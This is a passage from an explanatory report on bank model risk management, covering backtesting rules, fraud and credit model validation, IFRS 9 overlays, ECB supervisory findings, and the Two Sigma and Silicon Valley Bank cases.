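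The US rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote that month. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), gives the date of the vote as 10 December. The older US rule, as it stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), has banks count their exceptions each quarter over the previous 250 business days.

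The European Union has applied the rest of the Basel package since January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk by two years, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules*. On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a further measure that lets banks use a multiplier to offset increases in their capital requirements for three years from January 2027. Parliament and the member states had at least three months to object, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission wanted to protect EU banks from competitors in countries that were also delaying, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026).

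Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported in November that risk managers expect few desks to use their own models even after these reforms. The best-developed outcome test in banking may therefore soon determine the capital requirements for only a few desks. Banks still have good reason to run the test for their own purposes, because a standard formula doesn't show a trading desk whether its own risk estimates are right.

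### Why loans are harder to check

Banks wait longer for results on loans and can learn less from them. Suppose a model predicts that 80 of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 120 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 9, and chance would almost never produce an excess of 40. But borrowers tend to default together when unemployment rises. If a recession raises everyone's risk by half, about 120 will default even if the model is right on average over good and bad years. For judging the overall default rate, one year of results from 10,000 loans is therefore closer to a single observation than to 10,000.

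The validator can learn more by comparing borrowers within the same year. A recession affects most borrowers, so if the model works, those it rated riskiest should still default more often than those it rated safest. If they don't, the recession is unlikely to explain why.

The bank also sees outcomes only for the people it lends to. If a model wrongly refuses reliable applicants with short credit histories, the bank never learns that they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of applicants just below the pass mark. If it made 200 loans of $5,000 and lost the full amount on 10% of them, the experiment would cost $100,000 before counting interest from the rest. That is not much for a lender with a multibillion-dollar loan book, though it would have to choose applicants who could plausibly afford the debt.

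### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Fraud models have many more outcomes to learn from, but almost all of them are uneventful. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments:

correct alerts = 1,000 × 80% = 800

false alerts = 999,000 × 0.5% = 4,995

share of alerts that are correct = 800 / 5,795 = 13.8%.

Only about 14% of the model's alerts are correct, although it clears 99.5% of genuine payments. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the model, because it classifies about 99.5% of all payments correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

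The share of correct alerts also changes with the amount of fraud. If half the fraudsters move to another bank, only about 7% of alerts will be correct, even though the model still catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. A validator who looked only at alerts might think the model had deteriorated. A wave of fraud can also make a mediocre model look better than it is.

The bank also has to choose the score at which it blocks a payment, and that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs $200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $5 in phone calls and lost business. For a payment with probability p of being fraudulent, blocking is cheaper when

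p × $200 > (1 − p) × $5,

which is when p is above 2.4%. If someone puts the cost of a wrong block at $1 instead, the bank will block payments with a probability as low as 0.5%, and many more honest customers will have their cards refused.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), identifies a fair-lending problem in these cost figures. If developers tune a model to minimise missed fraud and nobody reviews the cost of false alarms, the model can learn to decline a protected group's payments disproportionately, through inputs correlated with group membership. Such a model would do well in an outcomes analysis that counts only fraud losses. The validator therefore also needs to count the honest customers whose payments the bank declined, and check whether protected groups are overrepresented among them.

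### Outcomes the bank never sees

Unlike in the example above, a real bank often doesn't know which payments were fraudulent. A customer may not notice a fraudulent charge until they read a statement weeks later. If they never notice it, the bank will record the payment as genuine and the model's decision to allow it as correct.

Blocking a payment can also keep the bank from finding out whether it was fraudulent. The bank learns of its mistake if the customer calls to confirm the payment, but if nobody calls, the payer may have been a thief who gave up or a customer who used another card. If the bank counts every unchallenged block as prevented fraud, blocking more payments will make the model's record look better. If it then trains the next version on those records, the new model will learn from legitimate payments mislabeled as fraud.

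A bank can measure the problem by letting a random sample of flagged payments through and covering any losses itself. In the example, releasing 2% of the 5,795 flagged payments would let through 116, of which about 16 would be fraudulent. At $200 each, the bank would lose about $3,200. One sample would give only a rough estimate of the share of correct alerts, between about 8% and 20%, but the bank could repeat the exercise every month.

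Money laundering models are harder to check because there is usually no customer to complain. The bank doesn't know how many of its customers are launderers or what share of them the model catches. It can count how often its investigators decide to report an alert to the authorities, but this measures whether staff agree with the model's alerts. If investigators rely on the same familiar patterns as the model, they will confirm its alerts and miss the same crimes.

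Checking unflagged customers at random doesn't help much either. If one customer in 1,000 is laundering money, a sample of 2,000 will contain two launderers on average and none about 14% of the time, and investigators might not recognise them. Investigators would probably find more by sampling customers who scored just below the alert threshold, but that would miss launderers with very low scores. People who review frontier AI for rare and severe harms have even less of a record to check against.

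### Criminals who adapt

Even a complete record of last year's fraud would be an imperfect guide to this year's, because criminals look for ways around the model. If a bank starts blocking first payments above $500 to unfamiliar merchants, thieves can try $490. The older data contain few such payments, so the model may still do well in a back-test while the bank's losses climb. A type of fraud that the model stops will also become rare in the bank's records, and a later version trained only on recent data may no longer recognise it.

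A validator can estimate how quickly a model's performance declines by keeping a frozen copy and running it on each later month's data. Suppose the January version catches 80% of known fraud in February, 74% in April and 65% in June. Yearly reviews would be far too infrequent for this model. SR 26-2 allows the bank to set a faster schedule but does not require one, since the Federal Reserve links the frequency of monitoring to the nature of the model and the availability of new data.

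Frequent retraining keeps a model current, but the version in use is then no longer the one the validator approved. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that SR 11-7-style review assumes a model stays stable between reviews, an assumption that continuous retraining violates. They propose an alarm based on the covariance between a system's decisions and the costs that follow. A bank would compare this covariance with the level it measured at validation. It could do so without seeing inside the model, so it could also use the alarm on a vendor's product.

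For fraud models, however, the bank doesn't observe what a blocked payment would have cost, or the cost of a fraud that nobody reported. Aldridge and Krawciw's fraud example uses synthetic data, so it shows that the calculation is possible but not how often models drift in real banks. Their survey found that 88% of finance professionals had no working governance framework for agentic AI, but the respondents chose to answer a LinkedIn poll, and the question was not about fraud models.

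### How supervisors have judged these models

The 2021 US statement, since withdrawn, left banks free to accept more money-laundering alerts in order to miss less crime. The fraud example shows how many more false alerts this can create. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold so that the model catches 90% of fraud instead of 80%, but wrongly flags 1.5% of genuine payments instead of 0.5%. The model catches another 100 frauds but creates 9,990 more false alerts, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 14% to under 6%. A validator can't tell from these percentages alone whether the change is an improvement, because that depends on how much harm each missed crime does and how many alerts the staff can investigate properly.

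Now that the statement is gone, banks have only the Federal Reserve's general advice in SR 26-2 that the approach to outcomes analysis depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and the available data. That advice is reasonable, but a bank with very little data on actual laundering could use it to justify doing hardly any analysis.

The Dutch central bank, DNB, took a firmer position and ended up in court. In 2019 it issued a formal instruction to bunq, an online bank, over how it screened its customers. Dutch banks have to establish why a customer wants an account and watch for transactions that don't fit. According to *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, bunq met the first duty using information it already held. DNB thought this inadequate. It also objected that bunq gave all its retail customers the same profile,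 because it believed this left bunq unable to tell whether a given customer's transactions were unusual.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. If a bank uses a single profile for all customers, a €9,000 transfer may look equally odd from a student and from the owner of a busy restaurant. But a money launderer has good reason to lie on a questionnaire about the purpose of an account, and may find it harder to make months of transactions look innocent. bunq (2022) called DNB's strategy antiquated and ineffective, and said it had long argued for using technology such as artificial intelligence instead.

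On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest court for such disputes, ruled for bunq on the screening method. According to the tribunal's summary in Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam’s bunq wins AML appeal against DNB*, DNB had not proved that the method broke the law or made clear why bunq needed to ask certain existing business customers more questions. The tribunal also rejected DNB's objection to the shared profile.

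The press reported the ruling as permission to use AI, as in DutchNews' *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022), but bunq lost on several other points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists failures to investigate where a customer's money came from, to establish who ultimately owned a business, and to follow the stricter rules for politically exposed persons. These are people who pose a higher risk of corruption because they hold prominent public positions.

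DNB won on points about whether the bank had taken particular steps, which a supervisor can usually check in the customer's file. It lost where it had to show that a method of spotting suspicious behaviour was inadequate, which is hard without knowing how many launderers the method missed. bunq would have had the same difficulty if the law had required it to prove that its method worked.

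## Correcting a model's output when its flaws are known

A bank often learns that a model misses something long before it can build a better one. Rebuilding and revalidating a credit model may take a year or more, but the bank has to publish accounts every few months. In the meantime it can correct the old model's output with an overlay based on judgement or a separate calculation. UK rules call this a post-model adjustment.

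Most of the published evidence on overlays concerns loan losses. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that British and EU banks follow, a bank sets money aside for the losses it expects, even on loans that customers are still repaying. This money, called the loss allowance or provision, comes out of profit, so an overlay that adds £1 million to the allowance reduces the year's profit before tax by £1 million.

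### From a known limitation to an adjustment

Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion to businesses. Its model estimates that 2% will default within a year, and the bank expects to lose 40% of what each defaulter owes (the loss given default). The expected loss is

2% × 40% × £1 billion = £8 million.

The process starts when someone finds a limitation in the model. In this case, a fifth of the bank's lending went to hotels, and the government has just closed the borders. The model still gives hotels a 2% probability of default because its training data contain no year in which people stopped travelling.

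The bank then estimates the effect. An analyst might go through the accounts of 30 hotels, work out which could pay their interest on half their usual revenue, and conclude that about 6% of hotels will default. The overlay is

(6% − 2%) × 40% × £200 million = £3.2 million,

which brings the total to £11.2 million. The analyst subtracts the 2% because the model's £8 million already includes £1.6 million for hotels. If the analyst had settled on 5% or 8%, the overlay would have been £2.4 million or £4.8 million.

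Someone who did not propose the overlay should then review and approve it. That person can ask whether the 30 hotels were typical, whether the bank would still lose only 40% when nobody wants to buy a hotel, and whether airport restaurants have the same problem. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how the model works, so the review is no harder for a boosted-tree model than for a scorecard.

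The bank also needs a condition for removing the overlay. As hotels start to miss payments, the model's estimate for them may rise to 4%, and the overlay should then shrink to £1.6 million. If the bank leaves it at £3.2 million, it counts some of the expected losses twice and holds £6.4 million against hotels instead of £4.8 million. The bank can check how much of the problem the model's estimate now includes by running the hotel loans through the model every quarter, since an opaque model's design doesn't show this. The bank could agree in advance to drop the overlay once the model's estimate is within half a percentage point of the analyst's.

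### Changes inside the model, safety margins and limits on use

*Overlays and in-model adjustments* (McCaul and Walter, 2023), an article by two European Central Bank (ECB) officials, distinguishes between two kinds of correction. A bank applies an overlay after the model has run, whereas an in-model adjustment changes the inputs or parameters before or during the run. The bank in the example could raise the default probability for hotels to 6% inside the model. The total would again be £11.2 million, but the 6% would also reach any other system that uses the model's output, such as the one that prices new loans. This is an advantage if the 6% is right, but the correction is harder to spot than an overlay because managers see a single figure of £11.2 million.

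A boosted-tree model may have no parameter for hotels that developers could raise. They could enter lower revenue for every hotel, but that change would pass through thousands of splits and might affect the output in ways nobody expected. An overlay avoids this by adjusting the output and leaving the model unchanged, much as a filter on an AI system's output does.

A margin of conservatism has a different purpose. An overlay should be the bank's best estimate of what the model misses, while a margin deliberately makes the figure more cautious because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the 2% came from 1,000 past loans, of which 20 defaulted. If defaults were independent, the standard error would be

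√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44 percentage points.

A cautious bank might use the upper end of a one-sided 95% range, which is 2% + 1.645 × 0.44% = 2.73%, and raise its estimate of expected loss from £8 million to £10.9 million. With 10,000 past loans and the same default rate, the upper end would be only 2.23%.

A margin like this covers only the uncertainty that someone has measured. If all 1,000 loans date from boom years and 5% of borrowers default in a recession, 2.73% isn't cautious. In guidance that SR 26-2 has since replaced, the OCC (2011) warned that an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative. It also warned that a bank with a comfortable margin may not bother to improve the model, and that people discount figures they believe to be padded. If three models feed into one another and each adds 20% padding, the final figure is 73% too high.

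Margins make more sense for calculating capital, where supervisors want banks to err on the side of caution, than for loss allowances, which should show what the bank expects to lose.

The bank can also limit what it uses the model for. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests that banks consider barring the use of a model with significant deficiencies for specific purposes. The bank in the example might keep the model for shops and factories but have credit staff assess every new hotel loan. It may need this limit as well as the £3.2 million overlay, because the overlay corrects the total for hotels but doesn't show which hotels are likely to fail.

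### Loan losses in the pandemic

Models of loan losses usually link defaults to the state of the economy, but that relationship did not hold in 2020. Suppose a model fitted to earlier recessions adds half a percentage point to the probability of default for each 1% fall in national output. If output falls by 8%, the model raises the probability from 2% to 6% and the expected loss on £1 billion of loans from £8 million to £24 million. But in 2020 governments paid wages and guaranteed loans, and lenders let customers postpone payments, so many borrowers who would have defaulted in an ordinary recession did not.

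The same model could then be wrong in the other direction. When output recovered, the model would lower its estimate, just as government support was ending and postponed payments were falling due. A bank might therefore have needed one overlay to reduce the model's figure one year and another to increase it the next.

Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), an accounting firm's study of 26 banks' annual reports, dates the first overlays to 2020. The OCC had already discussed judgemental adjustments like these in 2011, but the pandemic made them common. On average, overlays made up 14% of the banks' loss allowances at the end of 2020 and 16% a year later. In 2021 the change in overlays equalled 48% of the loss charge from the models.

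### What the European Central Bank found

Many banks kept their overlays after the pandemic because other risks followed for which they had little historical data. In November 2022 the ECB asked 51 banks, almost half of those it supervises directly, how they were providing for disrupted energy supplies, supply-chain problems, environmental damage, inflation and geopolitical conflict. A year later it repeated the exercise with 53 banks and added high interest rates to the list of risks. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports the results, mostly for the original 51 banks so that the two years are comparable.

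Most banks made some adjustment for each new risk, usually an overlay. The second review gives these shares for two of the risks (the last figure for geopolitical risk is the remainder):

| How banks covered the risk | Climate and environment | Geopolitics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlay or in-model adjustment | 55% | 67% |
| Only through their existing models of the wider economy | 12% | 19% |
| Not at all | 33% | 14% |

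The ECB objects to relying on existing models of the economy because they work with broad averages. A trade war might leave total output unchanged and still bankrupt companies that depend on exports.

The 55% for climate and environmental risk was up from 16% a year earlier, which the ECB took as a sign that banks had accepted its recommendations. But the figures come from banks' answers to a questionnaire, and by the second round the banks knew which answers the ECB wanted. The ECB also noted that some banks used more sophisticated methods than others. The rise therefore shows that many more banks were setting something aside, but it doesn't establish whether the amounts were right.

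The reviews found several faults in how banks calculated their overlays. Some used "umbrella overlays", single sums that covered many unrelated risks. If a bank sets aside £50 million for "global uncertainty", nobody can later compare that sum with a particular outcome or tell which event should lead the bank to remove it. In the second review, a third of the banks still lacked a sound process for using information and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Only about half had an interest-rate overlay specifically for commercial property, where borrowers often have to refinance large loans.

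Most banks also added overlays to the total expected loss without working out whether more borrowers would default or each default would cost more. This can produce too small a figure, because the two effects multiply. Suppose a slump doubles the default probability in the first example to 4% and raises the loss on each default from 40% to 60%. Taken separately, the first change adds £8 million and the second £4 million. But

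4% × 60% × £1 billion = £24 million,

which is £16 million more than the original £8 million. A bank that simply added the two separate effects would be £4 million short.

The most serious fault concerned the stages into which IFRS 9 divides loans. For a Stage 1 loan, the bank provides for losses from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, it moves the loan to Stage 2 and provides for losses over the loan's remaining life. Stage 3 is for loans already in default or close to it.

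In the hotel example, the analyst's 6% implies that the risk has tripled, so the loans should probably move to Stage 2. If they have four years left and the risk stays at 6% a year, the chance of default over their life is 1 − 0.94⁴, or 21.9%. Ignoring repayments and interest, the expected loss on hotels is

21.9% × 40% × £200 million = £17.5 million,

compared with £4.8 million for one year. A bank that adds its £3.2 million overlay and leaves the hotels in Stage 1 has made only a fifth of the correction that its own estimate calls for. In the second review, only 49% of banks said that their adjustments affected the staging of loans even partly, up from 43%.

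Banks with these weaker methods also held smaller allowances relative to their loans. In the first review, McCaul and Walter found significantly lower allowances at the 31 banks that made overlays only to the total than at the eight that adjusted default probabilities. The ECB believes that weak methods lead banks to set aside too little. The arithmetic above supports this, but the comparison alone can't establish it, because banks with safer borrowers may need smaller allowances and also see less reason to invest in elaborate methods.

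The ECB rated the governance of overlays satisfactory at only 30 banks. At 44% of banks, it found no clear division of tasks and little or no involvement from the finance and business departments, so the risk department proposed overlays with few checks. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024* suggests that the ECB's conclusions could also apply to overlays that banks make for other reasons, such as a known fault in a model.

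### How large the adjustments are

The latest official figure, also from the ECB's second review, is for the end of 2023, when overlays made up about a quarter of the allowances on performing loans (those in Stages 1 and 2), with no visible downward trend. In September 2022 the median bank's share was 27%, but some banks had no overlays and others had shares well above 70%.

Forvis Mazars report a much lower share, which has fallen every year since 2021, to 12% at the end of 2023, 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Much of the gap arises because Forvis Mazars divide overlays by all loss allowances, including the large ones on loans already in default. If a bank has allowances of £45 million on performing loans and £55 million on defaulted ones, overlays of £12 million on performing loans are 27% of the allowances on performing loans but 12% of all allowances. The samples also differ, because Forvis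 Mazars include British, Swiss and Norwegian banks that the ECB does not supervise.

Overlays have therefore probably also shrunk on the ECB's measure since 2023. Forvis Mazars attribute the decline to updated models and changes in economic uncertainties. The largest remaining overlays concern the economic outlook, especially US tariffs, and the recalibration of models. At the end of 2025, the share still ranged from 39% at one bank to −3% at another, where overlays reduced the allowance.

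### Room to smooth profits

Because overlays depend on judgement and affect profit, managers can use them to make results look steadier than they are. Suppose a bank earns £60 million before loan losses in one year and £40 million in the next, and its model estimates a charge of £10 million for each year. Its profits should be £50 million and £30 million. If the bank adds a £10 million overlay "for uncertainty" in the first year and releases it in the second, it reports a profit of £40 million in both years.

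The ECB looked for signs of this in its data for the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits before provisions, relative to their loans, also had larger overlays, while the provisions from their models showed no such relationship. The ECB concluded that banks could use overlays to manage earnings.

The evidence suggests smoothing but doesn't prove it, because smoothing happens over several years and the ECB compared different banks on a single date. Banks that make riskier loans charge more interest, so they might have both higher profits and a real need for larger overlays. Their models should then also have produced larger provisions, but they didn't, so this explanation works only if most of the extra risk was of a kind the models couldn't capture.

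Overlays can be large enough to change a bank's results. Forvis Mazars found that at one Swedish bank in 2025, the models produced a charge for loan losses and the change in overlays turned it into a gain. The change may have been justified, but a reader of the accounts would want to know the reason for it.

### When a temporary correction stays

Despite these problems, the ECB considers an overlay the best available way to cover a risk with too little data for a statistical model. It considers forcing the risk into the model worse, because this damages a model that may otherwise work well, and ignoring the risk worst of all. An overlay is also quick to produce (the hotel overlay would take an analyst perhaps two weeks), and people can see its size and argue about it.

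That convenience also makes it easy to put off rebuilding the model. The PRA has given British banks a similar warning for several years. In its *Thematic feedback 2022 2023 written auditor reporting*, it said model risk remained elevated and urged banks to question whether their adjustments were complete. It repeated both points a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2024).

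The 2025 letter repeated them. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) reports that borrowers by then faced different risks from those the existing models were built to capture, and that banks were partway through multi-year plans to improve or replace models with longstanding limitations. In the euro area, some banks still had adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, according to the consultancy d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026).

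### What British and American supervisors expect

SS1/23 covers overlays in more detail than any other model risk guidance discussed so far. The PRA expects banks to show results with and without the adjustment, so managers can see both the £8 million and the £11.2 million. It also expects an independent review of every adjustment, with more effort for larger ones. The reviewer should check whether the adjustment is still relevant, its reasoning and data are sound, and its result is plausible. The reviewer should also identify the flaw in the model that made the adjustment necessary.

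The bank should also record how it will decide when to reduce or remove the adjustment, and what will trigger a new validation if the adjustment lasts too long. If adjustments for the same limitation are large or keep recurring, the PRA expects the bank to consider whether the model's design is flawed and whether to recalibrate or rebuild it. Validators can use this test on an opaque model because they don't need to understand any of its splits to count how many years in a row the bank has needed a hotel overlay.

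In the consultation on these rules, some banks argued that overlays were an important tool and that heavy requirements would discourage their use. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) accepted the need for overlays under robust governance and made the final text more proportionate. The concern was reasonable, because a bank that finds overlays too much trouble may leave the model's figure uncorrected.

A recurring overlay doesn't always mean the bank has neglected its model. The ECB expects data on the new risks to remain scarce for the foreseeable future, so a bank that rebuilt its model might still need a climate overlay. Scarce data is a weaker reason for a hotel overlay, because banks now have several years of records from the pandemic and its aftermath. Since SS1/23 sets no time limit, a bank could avoid its own trigger by renaming the overlay each year, from "pandemic" to "inflation" to "geopolitical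 uncertainty". A reviewer could catch this by checking whether the overlay's size and the borrowers it covers have stayed the same.

The PRA also lists analysis of past adjustments among the tests for monitoring a model. Suppose the bank loses £2.5 million on its hotel loans. The model's estimate of £1.6 million was £0.9 million too low, but the corrected estimate of £4.8 million was £2.3 million too high, so the overlay made the estimate worse. One year's result is little evidence of a problem with the bank's overlays, and the analyst may have been right to worry. If overlays make the estimate worse four years in a row, the bank should question how it produces them.

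American guidance covers overlays much more briefly. SR 26-2, reprinted as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions them twice. A model that no longer performs as expected may warrant an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy, and a bank can use its monitoring of a vendor's model to support an overlay. The text does not call for independent review of overlays or conditions for removing them, and it omits the 2011 warnings about conservatism. An American bank could therefore keep the same overlay for ten years without departing from either passage on overlays, unless its own policy set a limit.

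## Acting on flaws found after approval

An overlay compensates for a flaw without removing it, so a bank must also make sure that someone fixes the model. It also has to notice new flaws and any changes made to the model since its approval. Little of this requires advanced statistics. At the investment firm Two Sigma and at Silicon Valley Bank, serious weaknesses remained for years after people inside knew about them.

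### Thresholds, changes and deadlines

A bank monitors a model by comparing its performance with thresholds. The bank should set these before it sees the results, because people who want to keep a model can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wrote that adjusting or rebuilding a model "is warranted" if results consistently fall outside the bank's predetermined thresholds. It softened this to "may be warranted" in SR 26-2. Both documents let the bank choose the thresholds.

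Defaults take a year to show up, so lenders also watch for an earlier sign, which is whether today's applicants still resemble those on whom the validator tested the model. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band i at approval and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 20% of applicants had low scores at approval, 50% had middling scores and 30% had high ones, and the shares are now 40%, 40% and 20%. Then

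PSI = 0.139 + 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.20.

By convention, lenders treat an index value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, and they investigate anything in between. There isn't much theory behind those cut-offs, and a high value doesn't prove that the model is wrong. But the index needs only scores, so it works equally well for a scorecard and a neural network.

The bank also has to control changes. Before a change takes effect, the developer should record the reason for it and run the old and new versions on the same inputs, and someone independent should approve the result. Someone other than the developer then installs the new version, because the developer no longer has permission to alter the live model. With an opaque model, comparing outputs is more useful than describing the change, since one altered setting can reshape thousands of splits when the model is retrained.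 In 2000 the OCC wanted independent review of every change. SR 26-2 mentions the frequency and scope of changes only as a factor in when and how a bank validates.

Finally, the bank needs a log of findings. Each entry should name one person with the authority to fix the problem, set a deadline, and state what happens if that person misses it. The Federal Reserve notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but SR 26-2 sets no deadlines and no steps for escalating overdue problems to someone more senior. Without such steps, validators have to argue for the same fix again every time a deadline passes.

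### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

SR 26-2 allows banks to use a model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, with warnings to users and possibly restrictions or closer monitoring. It sets no limit on how long this early use can last.

Suppose a wave of fraud hits a bank in March. The bank starts using a new neural network on 5% of card payments for 90 days, tells staff that the model is weak on foreign payments, and checks the results daily. In June the validators are still waiting for the training data, so a committee grants another 90 days. The new model has been catching more fraud than the old one, and the business unit raises its share of payments to 50%. In December the engineers switch off the old model to save money. If the validators find a serious flaw in January, the bank will have to keep using the flawed model or operate without one.

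Each of these decisions was defensible when the bank made it. The model's clean record will also look like a substitute for validation, though it is a poor one. A flaw that causes a large loss in one year out of ten on average has a 90% chance of causing none in the first year. JPMorgan ran one of its VaR models for several years without approval.

A bank can guard against this by making the exception expire automatically. On day 91, the software would send all payments back to the old model unless a named executive had signed an extension. That works only if the old model is still running, so the bank has to pay for both. The old model may also let through more fraud, which could be a good reason for an extension. But the executive would have to extend the exception to keep the new model in use, so the validators wouldn't have to ask for its removal.

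### Two Sigma's unlocked models

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that trades on the forecasts of computer models. The guidance on model risk is for banks, so it never applied to Two Sigma, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act against an investment adviser that fails to protect its clients. The SEC found in an order issued on 16 January 2025 that Two Sigma's employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its models by March 2019, and that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, and had repaid $165 million to the clients it harmed.

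In September 2025 the SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, and prosecutors charged him with fraud and money laundering. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told the firm that these models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of the firm's other models.

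Copying matters because a firm that combines several forecasts relies on them being different. Suppose three models each predict that the same stock will rise, and the firm invests $10 million on the basis of each forecast. If two of the forecasts are copied from the third without the firm's knowledge, it has bet $30 million on a single forecast. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

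Most of the alleged tampering came after review. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Wu waited until the firm had approved and released his models, then changed their parameters. He also allegedly tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and received about $23 million for one year's work. Prosecutors allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. These remain allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

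The weaknesses that staff had identified by March 2019 were still there in November 2021, when the alleged manipulation began. A log showing the age of each finding would have made the delay obvious to anyone who read it, and even someone who knew nothing about forecasting could have foreseen part of the problem.

The changes themselves were also detectable. A computer can reduce a file of parameters to a short code, called a hash, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single digit. A separate team could store the hash of each approved model, recalculate it every night, and investigate any difference without a matching approval. The modellers must not be able to edit the stored hashes. The team could also compare the models' forecasts with one another. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, which a computer can easily check, and a model whose forecasts suddenly began to track another's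 soon after its release would stand out.

Neither check would have caught a model that was misleading from the start. For that, the validators need to choose the test data themselves.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited their money, much of which it invested in long-term securities. When interest rates rise, such securities lose value because new ones pay more, and depositors can move their money to a bank that pays better interest.

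SVB measured this risk with the economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. To calculate the figure, a bank has to assume how long its deposits will stay, although most customers can withdraw at any time. Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and therefore $10 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of four years, which means that they lose roughly 4% of their value if rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes a duration of two years for its deposits, their present value falls by 2%, and the loss of equity is

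4% × $100 billion − 2% × $90 billion = $2.2 billion,

or 22%. If it assumes three years instead, the loss is

4% × $100 billion − 3% × $90 billion = $1.3 billion,

or 13%. A bank with a limit of 15% has now gone from a breach to compliance, although it holds the same securities and owes the same money to the same customers.

SVB did something similar in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits based on a study by a consultant and its own staff. It had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Such a change can be justified, because many customers leave money in place for years, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls this one poorly supported. Much of the money had arrived recently, the bank had little historical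 data, and customers tend to withdraw deposits sooner when rates rise rapidly.

The bank was also removing hedges that protected its income against rising rates, so its actual exposure was growing. The new assumption brought EVE back within the limits only briefly.

In the autumn SVB changed a second model, a stress test of whether the bank could meet withdrawals. At the end of August the test had shown a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October the bank adopted new assumptions about undrawn loans and intraday payments, which lowered the amount it needed by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why management made the changes, but it objected to restoring compliance by changing assumptions instead of raising more cash.

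The stress test was probably far too mild even before October. Examiners later doubted its assumption that many withdrawals would come only after day 30, and calculations showed that removing this assumption could raise the 30-day outflow by as much as $27 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

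The Federal Reserve had supervised SVB, so it was partly judging itself. Its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review, in less than seven weeks and with hindsight. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) makes a stronger claim about motive than the review does. In a lawsuit filed in January 2025, it alleges that officers manipulated assumptions to mask breaches of policy, Banking Dive reported. According to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the FDIC cites a January 2022 report to the board's risk committee that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling". In February 2026 a judge ruled that the former officers could be held to a standard of ordinary negligence in the $1.7 billion case, but did not decide whether they had been negligent (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers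 Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026)).

An accurate EVE figure might not have saved the bank. The bank exceeded its EVE limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022, and management did not reduce the risk. The risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The bank's policy had no specific reporting requirements for prolonged breaches.

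### Signs that were visible from outside

The problems SVB was late in fixing were as easy to understand as Two Sigma's. From December 2020 onwards, its internal auditors reported wrong data inputs and poor governance of its interest-rate models, but could not force the bank to fix them. In November 2021 examiners told the bank that its plans for raising emergency cash were inadequate. It had only partly fixed them when it failed 16 months later.

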